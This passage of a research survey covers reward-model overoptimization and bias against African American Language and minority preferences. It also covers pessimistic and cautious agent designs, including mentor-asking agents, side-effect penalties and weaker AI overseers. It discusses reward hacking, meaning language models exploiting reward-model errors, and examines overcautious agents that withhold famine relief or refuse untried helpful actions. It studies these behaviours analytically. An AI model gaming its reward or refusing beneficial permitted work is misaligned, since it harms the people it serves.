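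Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, address this problem for agents that learn by imitating an expert and may also practise in the real environment. They argue that if a cautious policy does all the practising, it collects data mostly where the model is already good. They therefore train a second policy, rewarded for uncertainty, to collect some of the data. In a 500-step episode, the second policy acts for 150 steps and the cautious policy for 350. They deploy only the cautious policy. The second policy earns its bonus only in states from which the cautious policy seems able to recover. The method improved performance on simulated walking, navigation and handling tasks for the same amount of practice. It still collects little data in states from which the cautious policy can't recover, even though an agent that ends up there by accident would need that data most.

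Who loses from pessimism depends on what the agent allocates. The hospital has to treat every patient, so a pessimistic policy gives each one a treatment that is common in the records for similar patients. If doctors rarely gave some group the drug that would suit it best, the policy will keep giving that group the usual drug, even if the few records of the better one look promising. When the agent divides a budget, a pessimistic policy can give some recipients nothing, as happened to the remote district once the health agency subtracted a penalty for uncertainty.

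## Language models trained against imperfect models of human preference

A company that wants its chatbot to give better answers can pay people to judge only some of the answers the chatbot might give. So it uses those judgments to train a reward model, which scores a language model's outputs, and optimizes the chatbot against the scores. How well the chatbot serves people whose speech, opinions or tastes are rare in the judgments depends on how well the reward model extrapolates.

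### From comparisons to scores

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, describe the usual procedure in three stages. Developers first train a language model on examples of good responses, which gives them a reference model. Then people look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to these choices. It gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y), and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns scores into probabilities:

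P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

If the first response scores 1 point higher than the second, people should choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only score differences between responses to the same prompt affect these probabilities, so adding 10 points to every response to one prompt would leave them unchanged.

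In the third stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model π to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. At the optimum, the probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

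Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged. It draws N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

### Overoptimization

Best-of-N picks the highest of N estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies to it directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how much damage this does. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, and optimized language models against the proxies. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in the gold score roughly followed these curves:

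best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The proxy's own score keeps rising, but under best-of-N the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found the same rise and fall on problems with known answers, which can be scored without a second model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small Llama model with an ordinary reward model got 79.3% right at the best value of N and 71.5% at N = 512. On the harder reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, its accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The KL divergence of best-of-512 is at most ln 512 − 511/512, or about 5.2, which is less than reinforcement learning often reaches, so a language model can lose nearly all its accuracy while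 staying fairly close to its original distribution.

Removing the reward model does not solve the problem either. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, treating β log(π/π_ref) as the score. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's responses can also get worse as training continues, even while the training objective improves.

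### Dialect

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on it. They took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt, and converted them to AAL using rules for grammar and spelling. All 17 models picked the better response less often in the AAL version. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, ranged from 1 to 7, and was statistically significant for 12 models.

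One preference model correctly scored a refusal above a response that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but it reversed the ranking when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?".

The models also gave the AAL versions of responses lower scores, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 (0.8 is conventionally considered large). Even when the prompt was in AAL, every model scored a reply in mainstream English higher than the same reply in AAL.

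These results come from converted text, which may be odd in ways that real AAL is not. AAL speakers rated the output of one of the conversion tools 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Nine models scored the AAL versions higher, six scored the mainstream versions higher and two showed no significant difference. However, these texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which weakens the test. The study is good evidence that reward models are less accurate when the wording is unfamiliar, but it doesn't establish whether they score human-written AAL lower.

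It is also unclear which dialect users want in a reply. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language (AAL) rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

### Opinions

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven reward models with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. The models scored every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted each model's scores into a distribution over the answers and measured how well it matched a group's answers by the average of

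1 − W/(K − 1)

Here K is the number of options, and W is the average number of places answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a question has four options, and a model puts all its weight on "strongly agree", while half of a group chose that and half chose the next option, "agree". Then W is 0.5 and the match is 0.83.

The groups ranked in a similar order for all seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups but only 0.05 among citizenship groups. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked badly, so the worst-matched groups were not simply the disadvantaged ones. Adding a description of a group to the prompt hardly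 changed the match, and often made it worse.

Elle gathered most of the data in 2024, from models that are now old. The method may also explain some of the agreement between models. A model whose scores barely differ between answers has a nearly flat distribution, which is closer to the answers of a group whose members disagree with one another than to those of a group whose members agree. Several such models could rank the groups alike without sharing any opinions.

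Differences in average scores between groups are weaker evidence of harm. Song and colleagues had eight reward models score 2,000 titles and abstracts from each of eight academic fields, which they treated as occupational groups. Every model's average scores differed significantly between fields. But an economist's abstract and a physicist's are never alternative responses to the same prompt, and adding the same bonus to every response to a prompt cancels out. These differences would matter only if a training method compared scores across prompts. Their size is also hard to interpret because Song and colleagues divide the largest gap by the model's average score, which gives −112% for a model whose average was negative.

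### Rare preferences

Training against a reward model that accurately fits a population's preferences can still serve some of its members badly. Suppose 85% of users always prefer a short answer and 15% always prefer a detailed one. A perfectly fitted reward model scores the short answer ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73 points, higher. If the reference model writes both kinds equally often and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, reinforcement learning raises the odds of a short answer to (0.85/0.15)¹⁰, about 34 million to one. The 15% almost never get the answer they want, even though the reward model correctly reflects their share of users.

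Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured how well reward models predict the choices of users with uncommon preferences. In the Personal-LLM dataset, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support. A standard reward model predicted 87.9% of the majority's choices but 56.7% of the minority's. In a second dataset, DSP, 5% of users held each of three minority preferences, and the figures were 78.8% and 31.5%. Random guessing would get 50%. A model that gives a response the same score for every user can't be right about both sides of a disagreement, and training favours the side with more comparisons. Zhao and colleagues adapted both datasets to make some preferences rare, so these results are weak evidence of how large the gaps are in commercial systems.

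### Disagreement among models

Pessimistic methods lower a score where it is uncertain, as in offline reinforcement learning. They differ mainly in how they measure uncertainty.

The most common measure of reward uncertainty is disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Thomas Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last two, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking (the exploitation of a reward model's errors). It also cites Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that the members of an ensemble can share errors, and that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

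Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one principle. Let p be the distribution of plausible scores for a response. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution q, but pays a cost of β KL(q ‖ p) for doing so. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

min over q of { E_q[r] + β KL(q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

To see why, let q* be proportional to p·exp(−r/β). The expression in braces then equals

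β KL(q ‖ q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Only the first term depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q = q*.

As β grows, changing the distribution is penalized more heavily, and the formula's value approaches the average score. As β shrinks towards zero, the value approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the value is exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

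Suppose four of five reward models give a response a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −1, while all five give a second response 1.5.

| β | Exact formula | Average minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −4.20 |

Under the variance rule, the disputed response scores higher than its rival when β is 5 but lower when β is 1. When β is 0.25, its score is far below the lowest score from any model. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, although they note that a variance estimate from five models has a relative error of about 71%.

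They ran no experiments. Their principle also doesn't settle whether to be pessimistic, because a parallel Bayesian argument gives the same formula with the signs reversed, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which rewards uncertainty. The case for pessimism therefore has to come from the danger of reward hacking.

Barla and colleagues use an ensemble of language models instead. They split the comparisons into separate subsets and train one model on each with a version of DPO. They then combine the models by making the probability of a response proportional to the lowest probability any model gives it, after an adjustment for each model and prompt. The models disagree partly because each happened to get different comparisons. Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO for four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

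### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

A method called PET has no separate measure of uncertainty. As Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, describe it, developers start with an ordinary reward model and repeat two steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt and select the one that scores highest.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower the scores of the selected responses relative to those of a reference model, while still fitting the human comparisons.

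In effect, a response is uncertain to the extent that its score could fall without contradicting the comparisons.

Xu and colleagues trained a language model with a billion parameters to summarize texts, and had a larger model judge its summaries against human-written ones. The table gives the share of comparisons the smaller model won, with its KL divergence from the reference model in brackets.

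| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

The pessimistic reward model prevented a collapse without a KL penalty. But an ordinary reward model with the usual KL penalty did almost as well, so the method offered little practical gain on this task. More interestingly, the best language model, trained with the pessimistic reward model, had moved about 12 times as far from the reference model in KL divergence as the one trained with the ordinary reward model and a penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had plotted quality against this distance, but here a large distance was harmful only with the ordinary reward model.

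PET's advantage was larger when the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. It scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

### Penalties for unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues measure how unfamiliar a response is by training a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses written by the language model itself. They multiply this network's prediction error on a new response by a constant and subtract the result from the reward, whereas an exploration bonus would add it.

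| Test | Reward model alone, best N | Reward model alone, N = 512 | Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty adds almost 10 points on GSM8K at N = 512. A developer who had instead chosen N well would have lost only about 2 of those 81 points, but that choice requires problems with known answers.

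Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on GSM8K, so the other two tests show how the penalty works on unfamiliar prompts. On both, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model did better than combining typicality with the reward. The penalty therefore helped on these tests by reducing the influence of a bad reward model, rather than by identifying the particular responses it had overrated.

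Larger versions of the second network predicted the representations better but led to slightly lower accuracy, probably because they could also predict the representations of unusual responses.

### Unfamiliar text and unfamiliar speakers

A reply in AAL could get the same penalty as a nonsensical one, since both would be rare among the responses the second network learned from. None of the work described here tested this. Yu and colleagues used reasoning problems, Xu and colleagues used summaries and film reviews, and neither paper reports results by dialect or type of user. What follows is an inference from how the penalties work.

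Under best-of-N, all N responses answer the same prompt, so a penalty they share does not affect which one is chosen. Writing a prompt in AAL therefore would not by itself put a user at a disadvantage. A penalty would matter if it were larger for replies in AAL. Suppose a mainstream reply has a reward of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.2, while an AAL reply has a reward of 1.2 and a penalty of 0.6. The AAL reply has the higher reward, but after the penalties it scores 0.6 and the mainstream reply scores 0.8. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested already favoured mainstream replies, and a penalty like this would strengthen that preference. Without a penalty, noisier scores could instead favour AAL replies, as noisy estimates favoured applicants from group B when the university used them without adjustment.

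The penalty can respond to style. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a long, wrong answer ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. They attribute its high penalty to its ignoring the required format. Penalizing that is useful for a mathematics problem, but a network trained on typical responses may respond to an unusual dialect in much the same way as to an unusual format.

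A penalty for unfamiliarity also wouldn't correct the errors that Mire and colleagues found. In the iPhone PIN example, both candidate responses were in AAL, so their penalties would be similar and the wrong one could still score higher. Developers could easily make AAL familiar to the second network, because its training needs prompts and sampled responses but no human judgments. That would shrink the penalty without making the reward model better at judging AAL. To improve the scores themselves, developers would need comparisons from people who speak AAL.

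Ensembles could exclude rare preferences in another way. If most of a small group's comparisons fell into one of the subsets that Barla and colleagues use, only one model would learn to give the responses this group likes. The rule that takes the lowest probability would then use the other models' low probabilities for those responses.

### Separate standards for separate groups

Developers can give rare preferences their own training signal instead of penalizing what is rare. PAFO, Zhao and colleagues' method, first trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons, then fine-tunes a separate copy on each minority group's comparisons. Finally, it trains a single model to reproduce the score differences that each group's model gives for comparisons from that group's users. This final model needs the user's identity and history but not a group label. The table shows the percentage of choices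 that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Model with user information | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Extra weight on minority data | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Model trained further on minorities only | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
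| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

PAFO improves predictions for the minorities with almost no loss of accuracy for the majority. But most of the improvement over the standard model comes from information about the user, and PAFO beats simple reweighting by less than 2 points for minorities. User information doesn't always help. Another personalized method predicted only 34% of the minority's choices on Personal-LLM, well below the standard model. First-time users have no history to draw on, so they would probably gain little from any of these methods.

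Developers can also change how training uses the scores. A popular algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average and standard deviation of all past rewards for users with similar preferences.

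Suppose past rewards for one such cluster of users average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and four new responses receive rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. GRPO discourages the first three because they fall below the average of the four. The personalized version encourages all four because their rewards are well above the cluster's past average.

Wang and colleagues tested this on predicting which film a user would watch next. Accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.7%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters narrowed from 12.5 to 11.3 points. In another of the paper's comparisons, accuracy rose by only 2 points. A rival method achieved almost the same accuracy but widened the gap to 23.2 points, so average accuracy alone would have hidden the disparity between clusters. Assigning users to clusters at random removed the benefit. The reward depended mainly on whether the prediction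 matched the film the user watched, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a learned reward model misjudges a group.

### Errors that do no harm

A wrong score does not necessarily make the language model worse. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this for policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest case they consider, the log-odds weight (or logit) of each response y changes at the rate

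π(y) × [r(y) − average reward]

During training, a response's probability rises quickly only if the response is already fairly probable and scores above average. Two kinds of scoring error are therefore mostly harmless. The first is a wrong score that is below the model's average reward at the start of training, unless the response is actually among the best. The second is a wrong score for a response that the model almost never gives.

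An error in the reward model can even help training if it lowers the score of a mediocre response that is more probable than the best one. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 39%, and a bad one has a reward of 0 and a probability of 60%. The average reward is 0.205. With correct scores, the mediocre response's logit at first grows about 14 times as fast as the best one's, and training can stall for a long time with the model giving mostly the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at 0, only the best response's logit grows.

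The proofs assume a single prompt, a simplified language model and exact calculation of each training step. The guarantee for improbable responses also weakens with longer training, because it then covers only responses with a smaller initial probability. Shang and colleagues used the theory to design reward-model tests that give more weight to harmful errors. These tests usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. The 4-point drop in accuracy for AAL is therefore an uncertain guide to how much worse a chatbot would become.

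Best-of-N becomes much more sensitive to errors on improbable responses as N grows. If 0.1% of responses have a badly inflated score, a sample of 4 includes at least one of them 0.4% of the time, but a sample of 512 does about 40% of the time.

A better reward model can do only so much for people with rare preferences, because the scores of improbable responses have little effect on what a language model learns from reinforcement learning. If the model almost never replies in AAL, correcting the scores of those replies would barely change what it learns. A developer who wanted the chatbot to offer such replies would first have to make them more probable, for instance by including some among the examples in the first stage of training.

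## How a capable agent could be made cautious about what it does not know

Developers who discover that a reward model misjudges a dialect can collect more comparisons and retrain it, but an agent that plans roads can do damage that retraining won't undo.

Suppose such an agent must build a road between two cities. A straight route through a remote valley would cost $10 million less than a detour, but the agent has only a few old surveys of the valley's wildlife and inhabitants. Three models fit those surveys, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Under these models, the damage from the road, converted to money for simplicity, would be $2 million, $6 million and $40 million respectively.

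Suppose a straight road through a valley would gain a region $10 million over a detour, before subtracting any damage to the valley, and an agent's models disagree about how large that damage would be. An agent that averages over the models expects $7 million of damage and builds the straight road, despite a 10% chance of leaving the region $30 million worse off. An agent that plans for the worst plausible case takes the detour, which gives up $8 million if the true damage is $2 million. Making an agent more pessimistic would not change its choice if its map showed the valley as empty land, because the straight road would gain $10 million in every model it considered, and its worst case would be the same as its average case.

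A fourth agent runs the region's relief budget and must decide whether to send the valley $1 million of food. There is a 70% chance that the inhabitants already have enough and a 30% chance of a famine that would do $10 million of harm. The food would prevent $8 million of that harm, so sending it has an expected net benefit of 0.3 × $8 million − $1 million, or $1.4 million.

Whether worst-case reasoning leads the agent to send the food depends on how it scores its options. If the agent compares total outcomes, the worst case is a loss of $10 million without the food and $3 million with it, so the agent sends the food. If the agent scores each action by how much it changes the outcome relative to doing nothing, the worst case for sending the food is a wasted $1 million, while doing nothing always scores zero, so the agent keeps the food.

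| How the agent scores its options | Road | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | Builds through the valley | Sends it |
| Worst total outcome | Takes the detour | Sends it |
| Worst change from doing nothing | Takes the detour | Keeps it |
| Valley missing from the model | Builds through the valley | Keeps it |

Caution about the road protects the valley because leaving the valley alone is safe, but in a famine, leaving it alone does harm. Comparing total outcomes doesn't fully solve this, because the answer depends on which possibilities the agent considers. If the agent also thinks that free food might ruin the local farmers and cost $15 million, the worst outcome of sending food becomes a loss of $16 million, so the agent keeps the food after all.

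### Planning for the worst plausible world

A worst-case planner needs a rule for which models count as plausible. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent that has one. The agent starts with a large collection of world models and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. It also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that people already trust. At every step it does the following:

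1. Rank the world models by probability, and take them from the top until the set M holds more than a share β of the total.
2. Score each policy by the lowest expected reward it would earn in any model in M, and find the policy with the highest score.
3. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities, and calculate what that mentor would earn in that world.
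4. If the mentor's figure beats the agent's score by more than a random margin, or if the agent's score is zero, let the mentor choose the action.

In the road example, a β of 0.85 would include the two most likely models. The worst damage among them is $6 million, so the agent would build. A β of 0.95 would include all three, and the agent would take the detour. The rule resembles pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, except that this agent keeps learning as it acts and can ask for help.

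Cohen and Hutter prove two main results. The first is that, in the long run, the agent's policy gets at least as much reward as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives ½. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

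The second result concerns safety. Take any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause it is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c·w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world model, and c is the prior probability of an imaginary twin model divided by w. The twin matches the true model exactly until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. The proof works because the two models make the same predictions before E, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c until then. If β is high enough, the twin is always in the set M. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds a better action or asks the mentor.

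The required β can be very close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions at first, which would give the agent evidence for the true model. If that raised w to 0.5, a β of 0.9995 would be enough.

The designers don't have to describe the event or know that it is bad. If nobody has ever built a road through an inhabited valley, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to do so. For the same reason, the theorem applies equally to good events, so the agent probably won't be the first to send the valley food either. The mentor has to send food first. If no disaster follows, the twin that predicted one is refuted, and the agent can consider sending more.

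The agent may also be too timid in general. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in which always planning for the worst case did more harm than good. Their agent ignores the least likely models, but its safety guarantee gets stronger only as it ignores fewer of them.

Both results assume the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can meet this condition by including every world that a computer program could simulate, but then no real computer could do the calculation. They say the agent is practical only when the collection of models is very simple, and a simple collection may well leave out the true world. The performance result also gives no limit on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

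Even with unlimited computation, the agent can be confident while missing a relevant fact. The theorem defines an event by what the agent has seen and done. Suppose the agent has built a hundred roads across empty land that looked just like this valley in its records. Another such road has plenty of precedent, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it, even though people live in this valley.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

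Without outside help, no agent can be sure of both safety and success. An untried action could lead to lasting high reward or lasting low reward, and the agent can only find out which by taking it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The paper's agent avoids it by asking a mentor whenever a situation is unfamiliar.

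The agent describes each situation by n numbers, such as slope, rainfall and distance to the nearest town. It works out the action it would take by default. Then it looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If the two situations differ by more than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise it takes its default action.

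This relies on an assumption called local generalization, that an answer that was right in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. More precisely, using the answer from situation s′ in situation s changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L.

Under this and some standard technical assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that over T steps, both the number of questions the agent asks and the reward it loses relative to the mentor grow more slowly than T. The agent therefore comes close to the mentor's performance while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. Plaut and colleagues also give explicit rates, which Cohen and Hutter do not.

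Those rates depend heavily on n. The theorem sets ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Ignoring constants, covering an n-dimensional space with points ε apart takes about ε^(−n) questions, which is a share T^(−1/(n+1)) of all steps. The agent also asks at random on a larger share, T^(−1/(2n+2)), of the steps that look familiar, to keep its default policy accurate.

| Dimensions | Questions needed to cover the space, 1 million steps | Random questions, 1 million steps | Steps before random questions fall to 1% |
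|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 10% | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 20 | 52% | 72% | 10⁸⁴ |

With 20 dimensions, the agent would ask on at least 72% of its first million steps, and a description of a valley might easily need hundreds of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are barely better than asking every time when there are many dimensions, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Because the algorithm starts with no knowledge, they expect an initial dataset would considerably reduce the number of questions.

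Asking a mentor has an advantage over worst-case planning when the valley needs food. The agent asks when a situation is unfamiliar, whether its default is to act or to do nothing, so the mentor can tell it to send food.

However, the agent has to recognize that the valley is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar data. Building such a detector remains an open problem. If the n numbers don't include population, an inhabited valley can have nearly the same numbers as an empty one, and the agent will then apply the answer it got for the empty valley without asking.

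The mentor may lack the same information as the agent. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's losses against the mentor's performance, so an agent that copies a highway engineer's mistake loses nothing by that measure. It may then repeat the mistake in every similar valley. A better mentor for this decision would be someone who knows the valley, ideally an inhabitant, but the agent's designers would have to know that the valley had inhabitants to find one.

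### Caution that fades as the agent learns

An agent could also become less cautious as it learns more. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, propose a method called RATTL, in which the agent has a belief b about which of several types of environment it is in. It guards against every prediction within a certain distance of its average prediction, and that distance is β times the entropy of its belief:

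H(b) = −Σ b(z) ln b(z)

With two types, the entropy is 0.693 when they are equally likely, 0.056 when the agent is 99% sure of one, and zero when it is certain. (This β is a scaling factor, not Cohen and Hutter's share of probability.) Ganguly and Křetínský prove that the resulting value lies between the value for an agent whose caution never fades and the average value the agent could achieve if it knew the type.

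In one worked example, an agent has to cross a bridge. It gains 100 points for reaching the other side and loses 1,000 for falling. It also loses 1 point if it sprints or 20 if it crawls. In benign conditions both actions get the agent across, but in adversarial conditions sprinting makes it fall. The agent crawls until it is 98.3% sure that conditions are benign, then sprints.

An agent with no extra caution would switch between crawling and sprinting at exactly the same point, so the example is weaker evidence for RATTL than it looks. If α is the probability of benign conditions, the ordinary expected value is −1,001 + 1,100α for sprinting and 80 for crawling. These are equal when α = 1,081/1,100, or about 0.983. Provided the entropy is below α, RATTL subtracts 1,100 times the entropy from both values, so the subtraction cancels out when they are compared.

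| Probability of benign conditions | Sprint, ordinary | Crawl, ordinary | Sprint, RATTL | Crawl, RATTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −451 | 80 | −1,001 | −682 |
| 0.85 | −66 | 80 | −531 | −385 |
| 0.99 | 88 | 80 | 26 | 18 |

RATTL penalizes crawling for a risk of falling that doesn't exist in either type of environment. If the penalty applied only to sprinting, the agent would wait to sprint until it was about 99.8% sure. Ganguly and Křetínský do point out that β affects the switch only when one action is more uncertain than the other.

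It is also unclear how this agent would become more confident. Crawling works in both types of environment, so it gives no evidence about which one the agent is in. Sprinting would, but the agent could learn about adversarial conditions only by falling. The lender likewise learns nothing about the applicants it refuses. Ganguly and Křetínský's proof that caution eventually disappears assumes that the agent keeps encountering situations that distinguish the types. A road planner that avoids the valley would need surveys or some other source of information about it.

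RATTL handles one form of overconfidence better than its competitors. Suppose the agent's average prediction gives a catastrophe zero probability. If the agent guards against predictions within some finite KL divergence of its own, all of them also give the catastrophe zero probability, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite. RATTL measures distance by how far probability has to move between outcomes, so nearby predictions can give the catastrophe some probability. In one example with an expected value of 57.5 and a radius of 0.25, the worst case is −3.4 with the KL divergence and −345 with RATTL's measure.

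But the model must still include the catastrophe among its outcomes, and the radius must be greater than zero. An agent that is certain of the wrong type has zero entropy and therefore no caution. The same is true of an agent whose map shows an empty valley, if it considers only one type of empty valley.

### Doubting the objective

An agent may have an accurate map and still damage the valley because its objective doesn't mention wetlands. Inverse reward design treats the stated objective as evidence about what its designers want. As *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) defines the problem, the agent must infer the true reward function from the proxy it received and the environment the designers had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

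P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(true reward) × P(proxy | true reward)

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the key assumption that designers tend to choose a proxy that works well in the training environment. The last factor is therefore large when the proxy leads to behaviour that earns a lot of true reward there.

Suppose the road planner's designers tested its objective of low cost and short journeys on dry farmland. If people cared little about cost, the designers would probably have noticed that this objective chose bad routes, so the agent can be fairly sure that cost matters. But no test route crossed a wetland, so the objective would have worked equally well in those tests whether people valued wetlands, disliked them or didn't care. The agent therefore can't learn from the objective how people feel about wetlands.

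Suppose the agent thinks that crossing a kilometre of wetland would save $3 million in construction, and that its other effects are equally likely to be worth −$5 million, $0 or $5 million to people. The average value of crossing is a gain of $3 million, so an agent that maximizes expected reward would cross. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) notes that this is equivalent to planning with the mean reward function, which ignores the uncertainty. An agent that plans for the worst plausible reward would expect to lose $2 million by crossing, so it goes around. It protects the wetland without being told to, which an agent whose fixed objective omits wetlands has no reason to do.

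This works only if the agent's model can distinguish wetland from farmland. It also doesn't lead the agent to help. Suppose no famine occurred in the relief agent's training environment, so its proxy contains no information about the value of feeding people in the valley. Even if the designers rule out negative values, the lowest plausible value is zero, and an agent that assumes this value would treat sending food as a waste of $1 million.

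*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to be risk-averse, including taking the worst reward for each state, taking the worst reward for a whole plan, and comparing each state with a reference point. The choice would matter for the food in the opening example. No published work seems to have tested inverse reward design on recent language-model agents, so the evidence for its benefits comes largely from theory and earlier, simpler experiments.

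### Penalties for side effects

Designers could also discourage an agent from changing the world more than it needs to. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives the agent several auxiliary goals and penalizes actions that change how well it could achieve them. Its adjusted reward is

R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / scale

Here R is the stated reward, a₀ is a default action such as doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the most future reward the agent could earn from auxiliary goal i. The scale makes penalties comparable across situations, and λ sets their weight.

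The auxiliary goals might be sending boats down the river and gathering timber. They needn't include the welfare of the valley. If the road reduces the attainable value of the boat goal from 8 to 3 and raises that of the timber goal from 4 to 6, the penalty before scaling is 5 + 2 = 7. The penalty is based on the idea that an action with large effects on many different goals probably also affects what people care about. It can therefore protect something the objective omits, but only if the agent's model includes it. An agent without the river in its model can't tell that the road will block boats.

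The penalty counts increases as well as decreases, so it would also discourage a clinic that made the valley's people healthier and more productive, if any auxiliary goal depended on those people.

The largest recent test is of a descendant of this method. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker AI models, called overseers. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the scores for that action and for the default. They also adjust λ as the agent acts:

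new λ = λ + η(loss − target)

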